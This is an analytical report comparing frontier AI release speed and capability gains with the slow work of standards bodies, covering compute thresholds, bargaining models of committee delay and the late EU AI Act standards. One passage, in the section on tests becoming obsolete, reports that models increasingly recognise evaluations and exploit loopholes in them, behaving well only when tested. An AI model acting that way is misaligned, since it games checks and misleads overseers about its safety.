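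The rule leaves out updates that keep an old name, specialist models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, and "Pro" versions that give a model more computing power. It also leaves out models reserved for selected partners, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make generally available because its capabilities had increased so much.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
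| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul) | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (9 Apr), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
| 2025 | o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
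| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
| Jul–Dec 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) | Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct) |

The Gemini dates come from Google's developer log (2026), whose latest entry is for 13 October. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) cover its launches from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.1, and its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) gives the month for Opus 5.5. The dates for the first Claude and the Claude 3 generation come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, and the date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most of the other dates come from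 Epoch AI.

The median intervals below, in months, assign each interval to the period in which it ended:

| Company | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.0 (2 intervals) | 2.6 (8 intervals) |
| Anthropic | 3.9 (3 intervals) | about 2.2 (12 intervals) |
| Google | 6.9 (3 intervals) | 3.2 (6 intervals) |

All three companies sped up, though the earlier medians are based on very few releases. OpenAI's is especially sensitive to which models are counted. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, is excluded because it scored 0.2 points below GPT-4. Including it would cut the 2023–24 median from nine months to about six.

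A second, longer window gives almost the same total. The EU requested AI standards in May 2023, and the first one with legal effect came 41 months later, in October 2026. The three companies released 32 flagships in that time, not counting PaLM 2, which came out in the same month as the request. The longer window adds only Claude 2, because the companies released few flagships in 2023. If they keep up the pace of the past year, they will release about 50 during a 36-month standards project approved now.

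### How much more capable the models became

Version numbers are marketing choices and a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same name but scored 4.3 points higher than the previous version on Epoch's index. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and its selling point, according to 9to5Mac, was warmer, more natural answers.

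The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score. Epoch AI uses at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, and estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them. As Globaia explains, the scale is linear but arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

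The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, at six points a year. Fourteen points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, the best score would rise by 42 points in 36 months, about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

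The actual gain during the terminology project was close to that, at 43 points. GPT-4 led with 126 when the project started, and GPT-6 Astra led with 169 in October 2026. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. Epoch's trend had predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range.

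A stricter count includes only models that score at least five points higher on the index than the same company's last counted model. Epoch has scored 27 of the 31 flagships from the 36-month window, and 14 of those 27 meet this test. About half of the scored releases were therefore small improvements, but a committee would still have seen a substantial one every two or three months.

The scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, and old scores can shift because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch analysis put it in April 2024, with a rise from about eight points a year to 15. The index doesn't measure danger either, so a regulator can't tell from a 40-point gain whether a model is more likely to help someone build a weapon, or whether an existing safety test still works.

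A single benchmark can go out of date much faster than the index changes. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that resemble video games. The model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. At the test's launch in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% for that model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, in a run the foundation verified.

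That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The 30-point difference may matter more to a standards committee than the perfect score, because a pass mark of 80% would mean little unless the technical standard also specified the software around the model.

If a committee had proposed ARC-AGI-3 as a capability test on the day it came out, the 12-week proposal ballot would have closed in June. By September, when OpenAI was reporting a near-perfect score, the experts would have been drafting for barely three months.

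### When a new model makes a test obsolete

A standard does not necessarily go out of date with each of the 31 releases. Management-system standards rarely need to change for a new model, and a test method can remain usable even after a large gain in capability, as long as the new model can be tested in the same way and the questions are still hard enough.

A test method is more likely to fail when people start using models in a new way. At least two such changes occurred during the 36 months.

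The first was reasoning at run time, where a model works through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Google added a "Thinking Mode" to Gemini that December. Before then, a tester could ask a question, grade the reply and treat the result as a property of the model. With a reasoning model, the result also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports most scores at each model's highest available effort but lists one Gemini 4 Carbon score at medium effort. If a test standard doesn't specify the effort level, two laboratories could get different results for the same model.

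The other change was the spread of agents. In May 2026 Google began hosting agents that plan, write and run code, manage files and browse the web. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. A test that grades one written answer covers very little of this work. An agent can write harmless text at every step and still delete the wrong files, so the tester needs a simulated workplace, a list of permitted actions and a way to inspect what the agent did.

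A standard's tests can also become less reliable even if no new type of product appears. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a standard's tests and still be unsafe.

For test methods, the relevant number is probably closer to two or three than to 31. That mismatch is much smaller, but it's still a problem for a committee that takes three years or more over each document. At this rate, almost any test method would meet at least one such change before publication. The timing of a change also matters. Reasoning models arrived a year before the terminology amendment's committee draft was due, which left time to account for them, but hosted agents arrived after its enquiry vote had closed.

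### An example: compute thresholds

Several AI laws treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can estimate this number before training starts, which gives the threshold an advantage over a benchmark.

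A common approximation for training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

The model performs about 2 × N operations for each token it produces, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the developer lets it reason for 50,000 tokens first, the number of operations rises about a hundredfold, to 10¹⁶. The model may then solve problems it previously got wrong, but its training total is still 9 × 10²⁴, so the presumption still doesn't apply.

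Inference-time scaling means using more computing power when a model answers, rather than when its developer trains it. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science. OpenAI released o1-preview, which uses this method, six weeks after the AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

The Act counts computation used to improve a model after its initial training, if this happens before deployment. Frontier models probably far exceed 10²⁵ operations anyway, so the gap matters mainly for smaller models that reason for a long time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold.

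Better training methods also weaken the threshold. Epoch AI notes that improved software lets developers reach the same capability with less training computation. Models trained at the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ therefore become more capable over time. A committee could keep the number current by revising it often, but to cover inference-time scaling it would have to change what the rule measures.

### Release speed is a choice

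Companies choose when to release their models, so the pace of AI releases assumed in this comparison can change. GPT-5.2, which 9to5Mac describes as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini, came out four weeks after GPT-5.1. Anthropic, by contrast, held back Mythos Preview. Governments can also intervene. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, when the US Commerce Department applied export controls. It restored access on 1 July.

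In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His essay, reported in White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow*, argued that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could leave more time to make them safe. His plan includes outside evaluators working inside the companies, and common safety standards among companies in democratic countries as a step towards international agreements.

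The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. Microsoft's chief executive backed independent evaluators but said companies also need to accelerate and spread AI's benefits. China's foreign ministry accused US organisations of "fearmongering" and, according to White, said China had no plans to slow down.

Within about two months, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies had probably done much of the work before Amodei's essay appeared, so these releases are weak evidence that they won't slow down later. But the releases show that support for the idea had no immediate effect on the schedule.

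A slowdown would help standards committees, but perhaps less than it seems. Two extra years is well short of the time SC 42 typically takes to produce an International Standard. If the best index score rose by seven points a year instead of 14, it would still rise 21 points during a 36-month project, about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

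## Why does reaching consensus take years?

The ballots and consultations for an International Standard take about six months, but SC 42 typically needs three and a half years to produce one. Experts spend most of the remaining time drafting and arguing. Economists have mainly studied the arguing, which they treat as bargaining between companies that want different standards. The best-documented case is the body that writes Internet standards. Bargaining noticeably slowed its work, but ordinary causes such as complexity and busy volunteers seem to have mattered more.

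### Waiting for the other side to give in

Suppose two companies each propose a design for the same standard. Both would rather have either design than no standard, but each prefers its own. If neither can outvote the other, each may hold out, hoping its rival will concede first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and Farrell and Saloner (1988) used it to model standards committees in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*.

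Suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 to each of two companies, losing is worth 6, and each month of waiting costs 1. Holding out for another month is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival concedes in that month, multiplied by the extra 4 from winning, covers the cost of 1. The two are equal when the rival concedes at a rate of 1/(10 − 6) = 0.25 a month. In equilibrium both companies concede at this rate, so the dispute ends at a rate of 0.5 a month and lasts two months on average. In general, the expected delay is (W − L)/(2c), where W is the value of winning, L the value of losing and c the monthly cost, so doubling the gap between winning and losing doubles the expected delay.

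The delay cancels out everything the companies could gain from winning. Each gets 8 on average but loses 2 by waiting, which leaves 6, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. If they had tossed a coin at the start, each would have got 8 on average.

Farrell and Saloner compared the committee with a market in which companies launch their own designs and hope that others follow. The market was faster, but the companies were more likely to end up with incompatible products. The committee did better overall, even after allowing for the value of speed, and better still when companies could also go ahead on their own while negotiating.

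### What the delay buys

In the example the two designs are equally good, so the delay achieves nothing. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a draft of an article published in 2012, assume instead that the designs differ in quality and that each company knows only the quality of its own. A company with a poor design gains less from winning and concedes earlier. The better design therefore wins, but finding out which one it is requires the delay.

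In this version, W and L are the winner's and loser's shares of the chosen design's value, and a payoff is worth less the later it comes. The delay is proportional to the companies' vested interest, v = (W − L)/L, so they agree at once if v is zero.

The table shows two cases. In both, we assume that a design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that payoffs lose value at 10% a year. "Value" is the expected quality of the chosen design, discounted for the delay.

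| | Winner gets 10 for every 6 the loser gets (v = 0.67) | Winner gets three times as much (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay if they fight to the end | 18 months | 55 months |
| Value of the better design, chosen at once | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Value of fighting to the end | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Value of an immediate coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of fighting, then tossing a coin at the best time | 0.59 | 0.55 |
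| Best time for the coin toss | 16 months | 10 months |

Fighting to the end beats an immediate coin toss in the first case but not in the second. Under these assumptions, the coin toss is better once the winner gets about 2.4 times as much as the loser.

A neutral tie-breaker improves on both methods. Companies with weak designs concede early, so if both sides are still holding out after 16 months, both designs are probably good, and finding out which is slightly better isn't worth a longer wait. The tie-breaker needs to know when to step in but doesn't need to understand the technology. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that it could be a government with a deadline, a large customer, or neutral committee members with the deciding votes. IEEE's rule that no single interest may make up more than a third of a voting group allows for such members. But Farrell and Simcoe warn that a formal coin toss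 would encourage companies to submit weak designs.

Both models assume that each side can block the other. A single country cannot block the others in SC 42, so the models suit disputes between large coalitions better than disputes with one stubborn member.

### When is a delay too long?

Real committees also improve their proposals while they argue. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, builds this into a bargaining model with the following symbols:

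- k + 1 is the number of members, each with its own proposal.
- c is what each member pays to take part in a round of talks.
- β is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now.
- q is the quality of a proposal, and q* is the lowest quality the committee will accept.
- ω measures the private benefit of having one's own proposal chosen.
- b is the concession the winner makes to each other member, such as a cheaper patent licence.
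- γ, between 0 and 1, is what a concession that costs the winner 1 is worth to the member who receives it.

In each round, members spend c trying to improve their proposals. The member with the best proposal then offers it to the rest, along with any concessions. If anyone refuses, the committee goes to another round. The committee therefore adopts the first proposal whose quality reaches q*.

Slightly raising the threshold for accepting a proposal can add a lot of time. If the best proposal in each round is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, a committee with a threshold of 80 has a 20% chance of finishing in any round and takes five rounds on average. Raising the threshold to 90 doubles the average to ten rounds.

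Some of this delay is worthwhile, because another round may produce a better standard. Simcoe shows that the threshold is too high only if ω is above zero and γ is below 1, meaning that members have a private stake in whose proposal wins and the winner can't fully compensate the others. If either condition is missing, members stop when the group would lose more from another round than it is likely to gain. When both are present, members hold out for another chance to win, and the winner can't offer them enough to agree.

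Companies often own patents or have products ready to launch, and standards bodies commonly discourage cash payments, partly for fear of breaking competition law. So companies negotiate with licensing promises and technical compromises instead, which may make the standard worse.

### A test on Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the Internet runs on. Its first meeting, in 1986, had 21 participants, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 (Simcoe, Greenstein and Stango, 2006, *Delay and de jure standardization*). The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. Simcoe used this change to test whether commercial stakes slow committees down.

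Comparing working groups directly could mislead, because groups with many company engineers may also take on harder problems. Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's standards with a control group, its documents that only give information or describe experiments. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents because, unlike standards, they don't specify what products must do. Both types go through the same process, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both. If commercial participation delays only the standards, the likely cause is a conflict over whose technology becomes the standard.

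Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. His main comparison uses 773 standards and 393 control documents. He measured commercial participation from the e-mail addresses on each group's mailing list in the year before a draft appeared. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days, and the average standard took 774 days.

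The estimate varies with the method. It was 6.8 days per point when Simcoe matched standards with similar control documents, and 5.4 when he compared documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3 when he allowed for contested drafts that switch from one type to the other. One such draft went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as information only. At these rates, a 30-point rise would mean a delay of five months to a year.

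Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, because they usually work on only one or two standards and can't offer patent licences or support in other committees. The evidence for this delay is weaker, since the difference within working groups was about three months and could be due to chance.

Conflict generally affected standards for applications and data transport, where companies were launching new products, more than it affected the established protocols beneath them. AI standards more closely resemble the first group because companies are still changing the products the standards would cover.

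Standards that took longer also received more citations, while control documents that took longer did not. This fits the idea that members who hold out improve the result, but important standards may also attract both more argument and more citations.

These figures are from a June 2010 draft, and the final estimates may differ. The abstract of the published article, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012), gives the same main conclusion, that commercial conflict contributed to the slowdown.

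### What bargaining does not explain

Control documents, which gave companies little to fight over, also took longer. From 1993 to 2003, the time to consensus rose by an average of 49 days a year for standards and 31 days a year for control documents, more than 60% of the increase for standards. The difference of 18 days a year adds up to about six months over a decade, close to Simcoe's estimate for commercialisation.

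The IETF kept slowing down after that. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues found in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021) that the time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Companies already made up more than 80% of participants in 2001. Even if their share had risen to 100%, Simcoe's main estimate would imply only about 156 extra days, less than a quarter of the increase. Conflict could explain more of the increase if each percentage point came to add more delay, as Simcoe found it did during the period he studied.

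Complexity plausibly causes much of the remaining delay. McQuistin and colleagues found that newer documents went through more drafts, depended on more other documents and set more requirements. Participants also exchanged more e-mails for each document published. But bargaining can add to complexity, because committees sometimes settle a dispute by including each company's preferred option.

*Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) gives a much higher estimate of six to eight years for an Internet document, about four times as long as it took 20 years earlier. The slides don't explain the calculation, so the figure from McQuistin and colleagues is probably safer. Their figure is also close to the average of three years and four months for 20 randomly chosen documents in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021).

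Those documents spent an average of two years and ten months in a working group or at an equivalent early stage. Final review and publication took three to four months each. In SC 42, most of the time also goes on work before the formal vote.

The causes of delay vary widely in Huitema's cases. The new version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, took more than four years, which included checks that few people would want a security standard to skip. Participants built and tested several implementations while researchers checked the design mathematically, and late trials found problems that needed more work.

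The delay to a document advising against two outdated encryption methods was less useful. It waited 280 days for approval, mostly because the IETF's leaders had to decide what to do with an older document and nobody was moving the discussion forward. The final check took another 99 days, mostly because one author was busy with other IETF duties. The quickest document in the sample took nine months, but it was an opinion piece and needed no consensus on a protocol.

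### Volunteers, meetings and comments

Standards bodies seldom pay the experts who draft standards, so finding experts with enough time is a common problem. Employers cover the experts' time and travel. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium or large company using a standard would spend $50,000 a year on each body it joined. Companies that expect little direct benefit may leave the work to others. This slows drafting and gives more influence to companies with strong vested interests, which can make bargaining harder.

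Meeting schedules add further delay. SC 42 held 13 plenaries between April 2018 and April 2024, about one every six months. Working groups meet between plenaries and the committee can vote by correspondence, but a question that the whole committee needs to discuss may have to wait for the next plenary.

Having to answer every comment also takes a lot of time. If 30 countries each send 20 comments and the experts discuss each comment for five minutes, the discussion takes 50 hours. This requirement protects people who have noticed a real mistake, but it also helps anyone who wants to stall. The IETF's 2004 review of its own problems, which Farrell and Simcoe quote, found no good way to deal with people who block progress without also silencing those with a valid reason to reopen a decision.

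Larger committees have more comments to answer and more schedules to coordinate, but it is less clear that they bargain for longer. In Simcoe's model, adding members can lengthen the delay or shorten it. The delay can shorten because each member of a larger committee has a smaller chance of winning the next round, and so has less reason to hold out for it.

Disputed concepts are probably a bigger problem for AI standards than for network protocol standards. Engineers can test whether two devices exchange data correctly, but they don't agree on what makes an AI system explainable or fair. SC 42's specification on explainability took at least 20 months longer than its specification on classifier performance, which has established measures. Two documents are too few to show that disagreement over the concept caused the difference.

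Such disputes can also make bargaining harder. Farrell and Simcoe point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) that when performance is hard to measure, participants become more sceptical of a company's claims about its own design. A developer may have good technical reasons to oppose a safety test that its model fails, but the rest of the committee can't easily tell.

Most figures for standards outside the Internet describe how long development took but, unlike Simcoe's control group, don't separate bargaining from other causes of delay. IEC reported a mean development time of 87 months in 1991, about twice SC 42's recent median. By 1999 it said it had developed 20% of its standards in less than three years. These figures show that long delays existed before the commercial Internet and that a traditional body could sometimes work faster.

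### Do AI companies lose anything by waiting?

Both the theory and Simcoe's test concern compatibility standards, which let products work together. These made up about 43% of American National Standards in 2006, according to *Four Paths to Compatibility*, and much of the rest covered safety and performance measurement. Every side has a reason to finish a compatibility standard. A phone is worth little if it can't connect to a network, so companies lose sales while they argue. Simcoe (2013) notes in *Governing the Anti-commons* that a standards body's endorsement may be enough to get companies to adopt a standard when the benefits of compatibility are strong, and that certification can add an incentive when they are weaker.

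A safety test for frontier models offers much less of this built-in reward. Developers can sell their models without it, and until it exists they avoid the cost of passing it and the risk of failing. So waiting may cost them nothing, or even save them money.

Suppose a developer that wants a lenient test is in a war of attrition with a group of governments that want a strict one. If waiting hurts only the governments, the developer has no reason to concede. If the governments prefer a lenient test to none, they should then give in at once, and the committee will quickly produce a weak standard. If they think a lenient test would be worse than none, perhaps because it would give unsafe models official approval, neither side will concede and the project will stall.

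This is an inference from the models, and it can't be tested with the Internet data. Developers also differ in what they want. Farrell and Simcoe note, in discussing Wi-Fi, that companies sometimes try to delay a compatibility standard when a rival is ahead in implementing it. By the same logic, an AI company whose models already pass a proposed test might want it adopted soon, while competitors that are behind would prefer to wait. Some developers may also want one international test instead of a different one in each country, or a certificate to show cautious customers.

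Lawmakers can change these incentives. If legal duties apply from a fixed date and a standard makes compliance easier to prove, companies lose money each month they go without it. If lawmakers postpone the duties until the standard is ready, companies save money by waiting.

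## Did relying on standards keep the EU's AI Act on time?

Relying on standards did not keep the AI Act on time. The Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and by then none of the standards meant to support them had legal effect. Lawmakers had postponed the duties less than four weeks earlier, partly for that reason. The Act is the fullest test so far of an AI law that leaves its technical detail to standards bodies.

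### What a harmonised standard does

EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985, with "essential requirements" in the legislation and the detail in harmonised standards. In its reply to an inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission described the process for AI. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, and JTC 21 drafts the standards. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry. The Commission then checks the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

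Citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If a company follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the matching requirements, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise. The presumption covers only those requirements, which are identified in an annex that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. A company that follows the standard on quality management therefore gets no presumption that it meets the requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

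A Commission spokesperson told Kroet, for *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, that providers can develop high-risk systems without the standards, but that the standards make compliance much easier.

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires them to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to decide for itself what level is appropriate and how to measure it, and regulators may later disagree.

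For some biometric systems, a missing standard also means the provider must pay an outside assessor instead of checking its own compliance. Smith, a standards specialist, says something similar happened under the EU's radio equipment rules. Nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment until 2025, when the EU got harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties.

### From the request to the first standard

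The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. These dates come from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. By April CEN-CENELEC had said the standards would not be ready until 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless issued a revised request with a deadline of August 2025.

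In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The draft on quality management went to enquiry soon afterwards. Voting closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft failed because too few countries supported it and those countries represented too small a share of the population.

The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for JTC 21. The draft's editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the committee set aside five days in March for experts who wanted an answer reconsidered. Discussing all 1,288 in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each.

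CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The decision took effect 41 months after the original request, and developers released 32 flagship models in that time.

### How many are still missing?

The European Commission's guide to the standards lists the ten areas the request covers. The table gives the main document for each area and its latest dated status. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

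| Requested area | Article of the Act | Main document | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | in development, Jul 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | in development, Jul 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | in development, Jul 2026 |
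| Accuracy | 15 | part of the prEN 18229 series | being prepared for enquiry, Feb 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | part of the prEN 18229 series | being prepared for enquiry, Feb 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | in development, Jul 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | cited, 14 Oct 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | in development, Jul 2026 |

The February positions come from ETUC, and the July ones from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The May dates are on the drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

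On 21 October 2026, nine of the ten areas still had no finished standard, and that had probably not changed by early December. It is even less likely that a second standard had legal effect by then, since EN 18286 was not cited until three months after it was adopted.

JTC 21's whole programme is much larger, with 18 published documents and 35 in development in July 2026. Many of these are unrelated to the request. Smith warns in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that some sources wrongly put the number of standards supporting the Act as high as 40.

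Standards for most areas look unlikely to meet the target of late 2026. EN 18286 took about eight months from the start of its enquiry to adoption, including the failed vote. At the same pace, the drafts on risk management and logging would be ready around January 2027 and cited around April, though a draft that passes its first enquiry should take less time.

### Moving the duties

On 8 July 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, signed the law postponing the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

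The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the duties start 16 months later than planned, on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start a year later, on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

According to the regulation, the change came partly because the standards were late, but also because alternative guidance was lacking and countries were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. So finished standards alone might not have been enough to keep the original date.

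The Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, ETUC reported in December 2025. That would have rewarded companies on the committee for delay. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, but the EU has now moved a fixed date once, and companies may expect it to do so again.

The postponement will also have effects after 2027. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies now have 12 or 16 more months to launch systems under this exemption. This matters more for software built into equipment that stays the same for years than for AI that developers redesign often.

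We can't tell from one case whether leaving the technical detail to standards bodies was slower than writing it into the Act, because nobody tried the alternative. Lawmakers took more than three years, from April 2021 to July 2024, to agree on the general duties alone, and adding test methods could have taken them much longer. They passed the 2026 amendment in less than eight months, but changing a date is far easier than agreeing on how to measure bias, so this isn't evidence that parliaments would write standards faster. The case does show that a delay in a standards committee can delay the law itself, even when the standards are voluntary.

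### Why were the standards late?

The first deadline was probably unrealistic. JTC 21 had 23 months to cover ten areas, whereas the fastest of the five International Standards from SC 42 took 34 months. EN 18286 came out 38 months after the request, slightly faster than SC 42's median of 40 to 44 months. JTC 21 therefore missed the Commission's deadline but worked at a normal pace for this kind of committee, at least on its first requested standard.

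It is harder to say whether the work also started late. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, only two months after the Commission proposed the Act, but the Commission didn't formally request the standards until almost two years later. The experts then had to write standards for a law whose text was still changing. The final text appeared in July 2024, only nine months before the first deadline. An earlier request would have given the experts more time but an even less settled text.

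Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes much of the delay to the size and difficulty of the task. He describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. He also says the Act requires standards in areas with no established state of the art.

Fundamental rights are one such area. Harmonised standards had mostly dealt with product safety, and the European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a written reply to campaigners that rights might appear to be "a new challenge". The draft on risk management has to help a company decide when the remaining risk is acceptable, for people's rights as well as for their health and safety. Engineers can agree on how much weight a ladder should hold, but it is much less obvious what level of discrimination by a hiring system would be acceptable, or whether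 a standards committee should decide.

This also made it harder to reuse international work. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management-system standard, for the Act's quality management duty, but rejected it because its purpose and definition of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286. In 2024 it also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC reported at the time.

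Joint work might not have been much faster. A logging standard that JTC 21 and SC 42 are developing together, under ISO and IEC leadership, was still unfinished in July 2026.

Standards experts appear to be short of time. According to ETUC, JTC 21 issued a paper in March 2025 on managing stress from heavy workloads. An EU-funded programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, but the average of roughly €8,000 each may cover travel and some drafting and can't replace an engineer's salary for long.

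Smith also reports heated debates in the committee over working methods, participation rules and governance. He attributes them to a tension between meeting the Act's deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. He doesn't say how much time these disputes took. They may partly be a result of the delay, since people argue more about procedure when someone proposes to shorten it.

European standards for much more familiar subjects have also run late. Smith points out that the revision of the EU's cement standard has taken more than a decade, and he also cites medical devices and machinery. He chose these cases because they were late, so they don't show how often delays occur. But cement raises few questions about fundamental rights, so its delay suggests that the European system can be slow even without AI's particular difficulties.

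### The emergency measures

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two points at which the October 2025 package changed the process.

First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. Second, a draft that passed its enquiry would go straight to publication, without the usual formal vote. The committee would deal with any enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

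ISO and IEC committees can also skip the final vote, but they decide whether to do so after considering the comments, whereas the European boards decided in advance to leave comments for the next version.

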